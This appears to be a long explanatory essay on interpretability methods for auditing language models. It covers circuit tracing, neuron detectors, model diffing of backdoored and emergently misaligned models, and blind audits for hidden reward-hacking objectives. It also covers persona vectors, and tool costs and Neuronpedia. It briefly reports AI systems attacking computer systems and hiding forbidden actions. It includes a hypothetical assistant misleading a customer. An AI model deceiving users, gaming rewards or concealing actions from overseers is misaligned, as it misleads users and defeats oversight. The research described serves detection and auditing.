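Tracing can show how a model reached one answer, but people deciding whether to use the model usually want to know something broader, such as whether it deceives its users. Suppose a researcher traces an honest answer and confirms by intervention that a particular circuit produced it. This doesn't show that the model never deceives. It may behave differently on other prompts, perhaps through a mechanism for producing false answers that was inactive on this one. The researcher also hasn't examined most of the model, including the computation that the error nodes leave unexplained.

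It is also unclear what it means to say that a model is lying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats as open questions what deception is and whether today's leading models have the cognitive states that lying requires. A model that repeats a wrong date it learned in training is mistaken. To show that a model is lying about a date, a researcher would at least need evidence that it represents the right date but gives the wrong one.

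### A circuit that fails on a paraphrase

In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a shop's AI assistant 20 versions of "Does this fridge have a known fault?" about a fridge model that has one, and it always says yes. In the trace, neurons that detect "fault" activate neurons for product recalls, which raise the logit of "yes". Keeping only this circuit preserves 95% of the preference for "yes", and ablating it makes the assistant say no, so the explanation is correct on these prompts.

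Then a customer asks, "Would you buy this one for your mother?" The question doesn't contain the word "fault", so the recall neurons stay inactive. Other neurons, which respond to hesitant buyers, push the assistant towards answering "Absolutely". The assistant has misled the customer, even though the researcher was right about the original circuit.

Testing more prompts helps, but it can still miss rare deception. If 300 randomly chosen questions produce no deceptive answers, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For an assistant that answers a million questions a day, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 deceptive answers daily. The calculation also depends on future questions resembling the sample, which is a bad assumption if some users are trying to manipulate the assistant.

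Examining every neuron doesn't solve this if the prompt stays the same. The creators of the *Neuron Persona Library*, an independent website, amplified each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons in both directions and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One neuron made it say that it was a smallpox virus. The creators warn that a neuron may act differently on other prompts. A neuron that has no effect on "Who are you?" might matter a great deal to a question about fridges. (The labels are also provisional, since an AI model assigned them and nobody has checked them by hand.)

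### Different neurons with the same signal

Researchers often find neurons whose activity predicts a behaviour, but those neurons may not be the mechanism that produces it. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) includes a useful check for this difference. One behaviour it covers is over-calling, in which a model uses an external tool when it shouldn't. It measures detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random case of the behaviour than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

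In Qwen3-4B, random sets of 13,440 neurons detected over-calling with an AUC of 0.994, and random sets of 45 averaged 0.989. The random sets matched the original selection's distribution across layers, so they kept some information about which layers to look in. But if almost any neurons in those layers can detect the behaviour, good detection is very weak evidence that the model relies on the neurons a researcher chose. Steering results were much less consistent across random sets, so the choice of neurons seems to matter more for steering.

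The same problem arises with *hallucination neurons*, a small set of neurons that earlier work claimed could detect when a model is making things up. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested the claim on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the model. Detection worked again, but the selected neurons were not the only ones that could be used. One reason this can happen is that the selection method penalises using many neurons. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the method may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. An auditor who then disables the selected neuron could leave the behaviour intact.

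Researchers also cannot assume that another model concentrates a signal in the same way. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) examined attention heads in five models. In four of them, including Qwen3.5-4B, a single unit inside a head detected the signal nearly as well as the whole head, with an AUC of at least 0.969. In Qwen3-8B, which is from the same family as Qwen3.5-4B, the whole head was also a perfect detector, but its best unit had an AUC of only 0.665.

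### Combining circuits over many prompts

One way to cover more prompts is to trace many of them and combine the circuits. Suppose each of 50 prompts has a circuit of 100 neurons, of which 40 appear in every circuit and 60 appear in no other. Keeping every neuron gives a combined circuit of 3,040, most of them irrelevant to any particular prompt. The 40 shared neurons alone may be too few to produce the behaviour on any prompt.

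Researchers can instead average each neuron's contribution over the prompts and keep the neurons with the largest averages. Arora and colleagues found their verb circuits using hundreds of sentence pairs, then checked them on new pairs with the same sentence patterns. Their results show that the circuits generalise to new words, but not that they generalise to other sentence patterns.

An average can also hide large differences between prompts. Here are three imaginary neurons:

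| Neuron | Contributions on five prompts | Average | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4, −4, 4, −4, 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

Ranking by average size puts C first, even though C pushes in different directions on different prompts. *RACE* (2026) would rank A first. It treats each contribution as a noisy measurement, estimates the average and variability of each neuron's contributions, and gives a high score only to neurons whose contributions are large and consistent. It can also compare the results with those from a reference set of other inputs, to filter out neurons that are active on almost everything.

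Scoring neurons by how consistently they contribute across prompts is a sensible way to find a model's usual mechanism. But someone looking for deception may care most about a neuron that does nothing on four prompts and has a huge effect on the fifth, which this method would tend to discard. It would also give low scores to two mechanisms that each handle half of the prompts, because neither contributes all the time. Grouping prompts with similar circuits before averaging would help with the second problem, but it would help with the first only if the researcher had already found a prompt that activates the neuron.

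### Comparing a finetuned model with its base

Developers often make a new model by finetuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Comparing the two models (researchers call this model diffing) narrows the search to what the extra training changed.

Comparing a finetuned model with its base model is fairly simple at the level of neurons, because finetuning starts from the base model's weights. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of one model corresponds to the same neuron in the other. A researcher can subtract one model's weights from the other's, or run the same text through both and compare activations. To test whether the most altered neurons cause a new behaviour, the researcher can restore their original weights and see if the behaviour disappears.

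Shone and Dunlap did this in the second part of their November study, using models that researchers had deliberately given known problems. Some had backdoors, behaviours that a particular trigger activates. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. They also examined subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to it. They located neurons behind the trained behaviours and used differences in weights to build auditing methods that could find those behaviours.

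They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had after the original training. Descriptions of the base model's neurons may therefore still be useful for the finetuned model, which would save an auditor from describing them all again.

Their most worrying result concerns unlearning, methods that try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that had been through unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' accuracy fell towards chance while their general performance held up, which by the usual standard meant the knowledge was gone.

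The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. The low scores therefore depended on how the questions were asked.

Looking at neurons helped explain what had happened. In the models that did best on the standard test, some neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but still fired weakly on other text. Their output disrupted the calculation of the answer, much like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. Infobae adds that in some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. With other unlearning methods, the model apparently still calculated the answer in its middle layers,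 then suppressed it near the end.

This is good evidence that a multiple-choice score can't show that a model has forgotten something. The study did not test whether the 14 models could help anyone carry out an attack.

A more basic limitation is that diffing can only find what finetuning changed. If the base model already deceives users and finetuning leaves this alone, the comparison won't reveal the deception. Diffing also works best when the finetuning had a narrow purpose. Commercial models go through much more varied training after their first stage, so many neurons may have changed for harmless reasons.

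### Directions for broad traits

Researchers can look for one direction in the residual stream that tracks a trait such as sycophancy, instead of looking for all the neurons and circuits behind it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call these directions persona vectors in their paper of that name.

Their procedure starts with a trait's name and a short description. A language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as one to flatter the user and one to be candid, along with questions that could bring out the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions, and a judge model checks whether each answer shows the trait. Researchers then average the activations for each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.

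For example, if the average activation is (2, 5) for flattering answers and (2, 1) for candid ones, the persona vector is the difference, (0, 4). Only the second number distinguishes the two groups. A new answer with an average activation of (7, 4) is therefore closer to the flattering answers, because 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. Steering adds a multiple of (0, 4) to the residual stream to make the model more flattering, or subtracts one to make it more candid.

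Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for evil behaviour, sycophancy and hallucination. When finetuning moved a model's activations along one of these vectors, the model usually showed more of the corresponding trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. A developer could therefore use the vectors to detect an unwanted change in character even if the training data looked harmless. But the developer has to name the trait in advance, and the instructions have to bring it out. The method would be much harder to apply to a model that concealed a trait from everyone who asked about it.

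Controlling these traits also looks promising on small models. Gazzetta.gr's *Μεταπτυχιακός φοιτητής βρήκε τρόπο να περιορίσει τα ψέματα και την κολακεία* describes Training-Free Task Vectors, a method by Gabriel Perin of the University of São Paulo and researchers at Google. It amplifies or weakens patterns inside a model linked to unwanted behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B's score for malicious answers fell from 95 to less than 1, and its score for sycophancy fell from 92 to 15. General knowledge and mathematical ability stayed largely stable. But changing the patterns too strongly can make answers incoherent, and the researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

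Backdoors have been harder to control this way. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting hidden misbehaviour. When they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models, this direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a stable benchmark score is only limited evidence that steering has no side effects.

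These results suggest that detecting a trait and controlling it are separate problems. Shone and Dunlap tested ordinary neurons on both, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose the neurons. As detectors, the neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

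The steering result is more impressive, because a neuron's output vector needs no extra training or labels. The detection result is still useful when labelled examples are scarce, such as when a new kind of abuse has just appeared. A company with thousands of labelled examples should probably train a classifier instead, but it might also look at neurons to learn why the classifier flagged something.

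### Blind audits

To test whether any of these tools would uncover a problem nobody had pointed to, researchers can plant one in a model. One group trains the model to have a hidden behaviour. Another group, which isn't told what the behaviour is, investigates the model for a fixed time and reports what it thinks is wrong. The first group can then check the report against what it planted.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned, for example, that reward models supposedly give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Four teams investigated, and three found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could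 also examine its weights and training data.

This is some of the most relevant evidence in the field, because the auditors didn't know in advance which circuit to trace or which trait to turn into a vector. But only four teams took part, and with three successes in four attempts, a standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. We also can't tell how much of the difference between the teams came from interpretability, because the successful teams could search the training data too. In a fairer comparison, several teams would get the same data and only half of them would see the model's internals.

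An audit should include some models with nothing planted in them. Otherwise, a team can look successful by finding something suspicious in every model it sees. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. If researchers add a behaviour through brief, narrow finetuning, the auditor can look for the neurons that changed. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such obvious trace. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, so this concern applies to their result.

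In a real investigation, nobody knows the answer in advance. When Anthropic (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used a tool that translates activations into text. Anthropic can check whether the tool's explanation fits the model's behaviour and is supported by further experiments, but it has no list of planted problems to compare with. Blind audits are therefore most useful for learning how often a team misses problems, before anyone has to rely on its judgement.

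### A shared workspace

Researchers would have less to search if many circuits passed their results through a common place. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that language models have something like this, a shared workspace of verbalizable representations, meaning ones the model could put into words, whether or not it does so in a particular answer. The proposal concerns how a model's circuits are organised, so tracing a single circuit could not establish it.

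In the Dallas example, "Texas" would be a natural candidate for the workspace because the model could write the word, though it never does, and several later computations might need it. If the workspace held most such intermediate conclusions, an auditor could monitor the workspace without tracing every circuit that contributed to it.

Gurnee and colleagues read these representations with the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used on neurons. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each input would change each output. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to produce one linear map for each layer, which converts that layer's activations into scores for words.

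Averaging can also introduce errors. If a small change to an activation raises the score of "Texas" by 1 at ten positions, but noise produces a value of 34 at an eleventh, the average is 4. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) address this in *Circuits Updates* with an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards groups that give poor readings. They report that the J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

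If a better lens finds steps that the original missed, then a concept's absence from a J-lens reading is weak evidence that the model isn't using it. A lens that produces words is also poorly suited to anything the model represents that is hard to put into words. Even an accurate account of the workspace wouldn't show how much of the model's computation bypasses it, and the computation that bypasses it could matter most for a claim about deception. Researchers could test this by disrupting the workspace and checking which abilities survive unharmed, since those would need some other form of monitoring.

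### Full explanations or useful tools

None of these methods covers everything a model might do. Researchers disagree about whether the field should try to reach full coverage or build tools that are useful without it.

Cammarata is the most prominent optimist about fully explaining a model. In his October essay, he calls on researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, and to use AI agents to test explanations at scale. He says his retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, comparable success with a language model could let developers turn down the parts responsible for cheating or deception, and monitor the model's internal activity while people used it. These benefits would be large enough that the goal may be worth pursuing even if the chance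 of reaching it is fairly low.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and judges progress by results on measurable tasks. By this standard, a crude classifier is better than an elegant circuit if it catches more harmful requests.

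IBTimes UK reported that Nanda did not consider Cammarata's essay a significant update to the big picture. thezvi calls it an important update, but also doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

Anthropic's position has changed more. Its team did more than any other to popularise the goal of breaking a whole model down into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research into how models think and generalise at different levels of abstraction.

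Lindsey's main reasons are practical. Developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. This reasoning becomes less informative as models learn to solve problems without writing down the steps. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies need to investigate what led to specific incidents. A full account in ten years would be too late for monitoring these models or investigating these incidents.

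This is a strong argument about what to do first, but it does not show that a full account is impossible or that partial tools will be enough. Those tools are easiest to evaluate on known kinds of misbehaviour, and the failures people fear most may look quite different. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. However, researchers on an ambitious programme without practical tests could spend years improving explanations that help no one.

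Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only correct level. A division that helps researchers control a model's output may not be the best one for detecting deception. If so, even a complete list of well-described neurons would not make other kinds of explanation unnecessary. Williams and colleagues would judge each kind by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

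By that standard, the two camps want to make partly different claims. A hospital can test a monitor for forged prescriptions by measuring how many known attempts the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms, without understanding the rest of the model. A developer who wants to claim that a model never deceives anyone needs an explanation that holds for untested prompts, and no team has yet published one for a large language model.

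## What the work costs in computing, software and skill

A non-specialist who wanted to check a result might start with the Dallas example, in which swapping Texas features for California ones made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento". They would need a model's weights, a computer that can hold them, a dictionary of features trained on that model, and software that works with both the model and the dictionary. They would also need several hours to read the attribution graph and enough experience to judge whether it is reliable.

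### Getting the weights

This person could not repeat the experiment on Haiku. Anthropic sells access to Haiku's answers but does not publish its weights, so nobody outside the company can record or change a feature's activation. The library Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) is for models with open weights.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library of that name and use it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters. When they suppressed the Texas features and strengthened the California ones, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that a small open model also works out the state as a step toward naming the capital. It does not test what Anthropic's researchers reported about Haiku, because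 two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

Access can be incomplete even for an open model. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a chat interface that Goodfire launched in September 2024 for exploring and steering the features of Llama 3 8B. Before the launch, Goodfire filtered out many harmful features, and it invited safety researchers who wanted them to get in touch. The precaution was reasonable, but safety researchers are likely to need those features.

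### Fitting the model into memory

Models usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB before any analysis begins. The same sum for other models gives:

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 70 GB |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1,000 billion | 2,000 GB |

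Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in Goodfire's November paper, uses only a few of its blocks for any one token. This saves computing time but not memory, since the next token may need different blocks. Storing each weight in half a byte would shrink Gemma 3 27B to 13.5 GB. But rounding the weights this coarsely changes the activations slightly, so the analyst would be explaining the rounded model rather than the original.

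Tracing requires memory beyond what the model's weights take up. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card (GPU) with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B, about three times the size of the model's weights, and up to 40 GB for larger models. When they published in November 2025, their library had to load the whole model onto one GPU, and they had tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

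Long prompts also take a lot of memory. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so the table of effects between features grows with the square of that length. Ameisen and colleagues reported 235 active features per token for their largest Haiku transcoder. At that rate, a 20-token prompt has 4,700 active features and 22 million pairs. A 2,000-token prompt has 470,000 active features and 221 billion pairs, which would fill almost 900 GB at four bytes each. Users of circuit-tracer can limit how many features it traces, but then the graph leaves some out.

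### Training or borrowing a dictionary

The dictionary can be much larger than the model it explains. Suppose a model has *L* layers and a residual stream of *d* numbers, and a cross-layer transcoder has *F* features in each layer. Every feature has one reading vector of *d* numbers, which makes *FdL* encoder parameters in total. A feature in the first layer also has a separate output vector for each of the *L* layers, a feature in the second layer has *L* − 1 of them, and a feature in the last layer has one. Since *L* + (*L* − 1) + … + 1 equals *L*(*L* + 1)/2, there are

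*FdL*(*L* + 1)/2

decoder parameters. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. With 16,384 features per layer, the encoder has about 1 billion parameters and the decoder about 13.2 billion. The total of 14.2 billion is more than five times the size of the model. Ordinary transcoders, which give each feature only one output vector, would need about 2 billion.

For the Dallas experiment, Hanna and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 per layer. By the same formula, it has about 84 billion parameters, 32 times as many as Gemma 2 2B. To make this manageable, their library keeps the output vectors on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed.

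The number of layers matters most because it is squared in the formula. Google lists Gemma 3 27B as having 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so a cross-layer transcoder with even 16,384 features per layer would need about 177 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for five sizes of Gemma 3, but cross-layer transcoders were trained only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger models have transcoders that cover one layer each and dictionaries that span four chosen layers.

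A university group can train one modest dictionary. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, processing each batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. But the model must first produce the activations, which then have to be stored. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token, so at four bytes per number, 8 billion tokens take up about 115 terabytes for a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them.

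An analyst who wants to trace circuits needs dictionaries for every layer, which takes a lot of computing and storage. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Producing them took over 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of storage. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor involved training more than a trillion parameters and storing about 110 million gigabytes of data, enough to fill 5,500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

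More computing reduces a dictionary's errors but does not eliminate them. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing.

Outsiders can avoid most of this because Google gives its dictionaries away, but they are then bound by the makers' choices, including the text used for training. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on ordinary web-style text generally lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations have them. Someone who searched a web-trained dictionary for "refusal" could wrongly conclude that the model has no such concept.

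Researchers might not need dictionaries for some questions, because they can use the neurons that come with every open model. Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders and think they are worth the resources they require, but they point out that the rest of their tracing method also works with MLP neurons and can still produce useful insights.

### Getting the software to work together

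Explaining an answer with features takes four steps: training the dictionaries, finding the circuit, displaying and labelling it, and testing it by intervention. Hanna and colleagues found several libraries for the first step, only one for finding circuits, and none that covered all four. Their own library covers the last three, so its users still have to supply a dictionary.

The software also has to support the model. By default, circuit-tracer uses TransformerLens, which has its own versions of common models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Anyone studying a less common design may first have to add it. The alternative, NNsight, supports any language model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. But in November 2025, circuit-tracer's NNsight option was slower and still experimental, and it could not save memory by moving parts of the model off the GPU during tracing.

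Users who bring their own transcoder must also upload its weights with a configuration file and find the texts that most activate each feature. They may have to write the code that loads it, too.

The most troublesome mismatches produce no error message. When Lieberum and colleagues trained their autoencoders, they divided the activations at each location by a fixed number, because typical sizes differ enormously between locations. Suppose the number is 10, and a feature fires when its reading exceeds 2. A raw reading of 5 should become 0.5 and leave the feature off. A user who forgot the division would see the feature fire and could build an explanation around it. Lieberum and colleagues adjusted their finished autoencoders so that users can skip this step, but anyone using an autoencoder without that adjustment has to know to divide the activations first.

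Hosted services avoid much of this trouble, but they can shut down. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated both its Llama demo and the API that let other programs use it, at most 17 months after launch. A student whose thesis project relied on the API would have had to rebuild it or change topic. Projects that run on downloaded weights and code are safer, though someone still has to maintain the code.

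A more basic problem, according to Michael Hanna's *Fellowship Proposal*, is that most interpretability studies use set-ups built for that study alone, because the right causal experiment varies so much between questions. Hanna, who is *circuit-tracer*'s first author, adds that the most robust techniques are also brittle and hard to use, so people turn to less reliable ones. If so, poor software leads to worse evidence as well as wasted time.

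### The hours it takes to read a graph

Computing a graph is fairly quick. Hanna expected the library to find circuits in small models within minutes on modest hardware. Understanding the result takes much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping nodes "highly manual". The acronym graph described earlier still had 55 nodes after pruning at the default setting. If it takes three minutes to label each node and compare it with its neighbours, this step alone takes nearly three hours.

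If each graph takes three hours, tracing all 20 versions of the question about the faulty fridge would take 60 hours. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of attempts produce a satisfying explanation, so each such explanation would take about 12 hours if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. These estimates come from the people who developed the method, and a beginner would presumably be slower.

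The labour also grows with the length of the text. Models that reason before answering may write thousands of words, and Anthropic says that researchers will have to improve both the method and how they interpret its results to handle texts that long. It suggests that AI may help with the interpretation.

### What an analyst needs to know

The mathematics is mostly linear algebra. Its central idea appeared in the Texas example, where each edge was an activation multiplied by a weight. Running an experiment also takes some knowledge of the model's architecture. For example, the Gemma Scope autoencoders for MLP layers take as input the MLP's output after the model has rescaled it, so a user has to record activations at exactly that point.

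Interpretability is harder to learn because researchers have not agreed on names. Ameisen and colleagues call a dictionary's learned units "features", but Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" because they reserve "feature" for the concepts a model is supposed to represent. Hanna and colleagues describe features as neurons of an auxiliary model. A newcomer who read all three papers could easily think they were about different things. Even people with some background find the material hard. The tutorial *An in-depth explanation about creating interpretability circuits* came about because its author struggled to follow all the mathematics in a paper on transcoders.

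A newcomer also has to choose among dictionaries. For the residual stream at certain layers, McDougall and colleagues offer four sizes and three levels of sparsity, or 12 combinations, with separate sets for the base model and the chat model. For most people looking for features linked to a behavioural trait, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 features, with roughly 30 to 60 active at a time. This advice is helpful because, according to McDougall and colleagues, there is no agreement on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder.

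Designing a convincing experiment is harder than running one. In the Dallas experiment, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and raised the California features to 10 times their original values. They restricted the intervention to layers 16 to 21, chosen to be late enough for all the altered features to have an effect. Anyone can copy these numbers and get "Sacramento", but a careful analyst would also check whether smaller changes work and whether equally strong changes to unrelated features produce "Sacramento" too. The second check matters because Korznikov and colleagues could make targeted changes to models about as well with partly random features as with fully trained ones.

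A lack of effect can be just as misleading. Goodfire's researchers found that some features steered Llama 3 reliably, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. Strengthening one feature usually worked, but preventing a behaviour often meant suppressing several, because the dictionary contained near-duplicates that fired on the same inputs. Claude, which wrote the labels, often mislabelled features that fired on punctuation as being about the punctuation, when they carried information about the surrounding text.

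Ruling out an artefact can also be expensive. Heap and colleagues showed that dictionaries trained on random networks can get good interpretability scores, so a good score may not reflect anything the model learned. To check, a researcher has to train a second dictionary on a randomised copy of the model, which roughly doubles the computing bill. People without training in the field would probably not think to do this, and those who do might not be able to afford it.

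Experience with other kinds of data analysis may not be enough. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools for explaining machine learning models, and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. These tools showed how inputs such as age or education affected a prediction, which is simpler than how features inside a language model interact. The study didn't measure how often people misread attribution graphs, but it is a reason not to assume that a clear display will be understood.

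There is less evidence about today's methods. Hanna says in his proposal that the lack of a standard approach has stalled the adoption of causal interpretability by scientists and practitioners outside the field, citing a 2025 review by Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart. Hanna knows the tools well, but he was applying for a fellowship to make them more accessible, so he had a reason to emphasise the difficulties.

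### What money can and cannot solve

These barriers differ in what would remove them and in how often someone has to pay. From the easiest to the hardest to remove, they are roughly:

| Barrier | What would remove it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Money, to rent a larger computer | Each user, for as long as they need it |
| Dictionaries | Money | One publisher for each model |
| Incompatible software | Better software | The people who write and maintain it |
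| Hours of reading | Better software, in part | Each user, for every new prompt |
| Judgement | Training and practice | Each person who interprets results |
| Closed weights | A decision by the developer | – |

Training dictionaries is the largest expense. It is not the worst obstacle for someone studying Gemma, because one company has already paid for dictionaries that are now public, but it remains a serious one for anyone whose model has no public dictionary. An hour of reading graphs costs less than training a dictionary, but the reading can't be done once for everyone, because each new prompt needs a new graph. A team can pay for more hours of reading, but only from people who already know how to read a graph.

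Hosted tools and AI agents can reduce several of these requirements, but they may make judgement more important. People who spent weeks programming to produce a graph usually knew enough to doubt it. If anyone can produce one in minutes, more graphs will reach people who cannot tell whether a feature labelled "Texas" really represents Texas or the label just sounds right.

Outsiders can't get the weights of a closed model, however much money, software or training they have. A hospital that uses such a model has to rely on analysis by the developer, or by an auditor the developer gives access to, even if the hospital's staff could do the work themselves.

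## Working with hosted browsers and shared code

People can now repeat much of the Dallas experiment on an open model in a web browser, without a GPU or any code. The main site for this is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, with support from Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and others. It started as a word game in which players looked at the text that most strongly activated a neuron in a small GPT-2 model, then voted for an explanation or wrote their own.

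The site is now much larger. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have none, so users will often have to work out what a neuron does from its examples.

### Reading a feature page

Users can search Neuronpedia's more than 50 million features and other vectors by looking for words in their descriptions, or by entering a sentence, which the site runs through a model to find the features that activate most strongly. Searching with a sentence is safer when the descriptions may be wrong, because it relies on activations instead.

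A feature's page lists the texts that activated it most strongly, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and how often it fires. The page also has one or more automatic labels and a box where users can test their own text.

The test box is useful when a feature has conflicting labels. On Neuronpedia, one AI model labeled a feature of Qwen2.5-7B "telling stories". Another automatic label describes the feature as detecting first-person narration in the past tense, especially the words "I was". A user could try "Grandpa told us about a dragon", which is about storytelling but lacks "I was", and "I was born in 1990, as my passport shows", which contains "I was" but hardly tells a story. If only the passport sentence activates the feature, "telling stories" is a misleading label.

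Some bad labels come from the labelling method. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B whose strongest activations all came just before the number 8. The older method, which builds on OpenAI's from 2023, labelled it "citation numbers" even when using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That method focused on the token where the feature fired and missed what came next. Lin's new method separately lists the tokens that come after the activations, and it produced the label "say 8".

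The new method also considers which output tokens a feature promotes. This changed the label of feature 5,943 in layer 21 from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities". Lin acknowledged that the shorter labels might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though he had not yet found an example.

### Making and testing a graph without code

To trace an answer, a user enters a prompt such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and clicks a button. According to Lin, the attribution graph appears a few seconds later. Clicking a node shows the nodes that most affect it, the nodes it most affects, and the texts that activate it. The user can pin nodes to a separate pane, group them into supernodes and name the groups.

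Hanna and colleagues link to a Dallas graph they had already labelled on Neuronpedia. Its Texas group has six features, in layers 4 to 20, all active at the word "Dallas". Its group for capital cities includes feature 5,943. That feature's older label describes a mixture of locations, political words and code, so a user who relied on it might have left the feature out of the route to "Austin".

The user can then pin the Texas group, click "Steer" and weaken it to see whether the model still answers "Austin". Weakening an unrelated group by the same amount is a useful control. On Neuronpedia's general steering page, users can also set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the seed, which lets them repeat the same random choices. Keeping both fixed makes it easier to tell whether a change in the answer comes from the steering.

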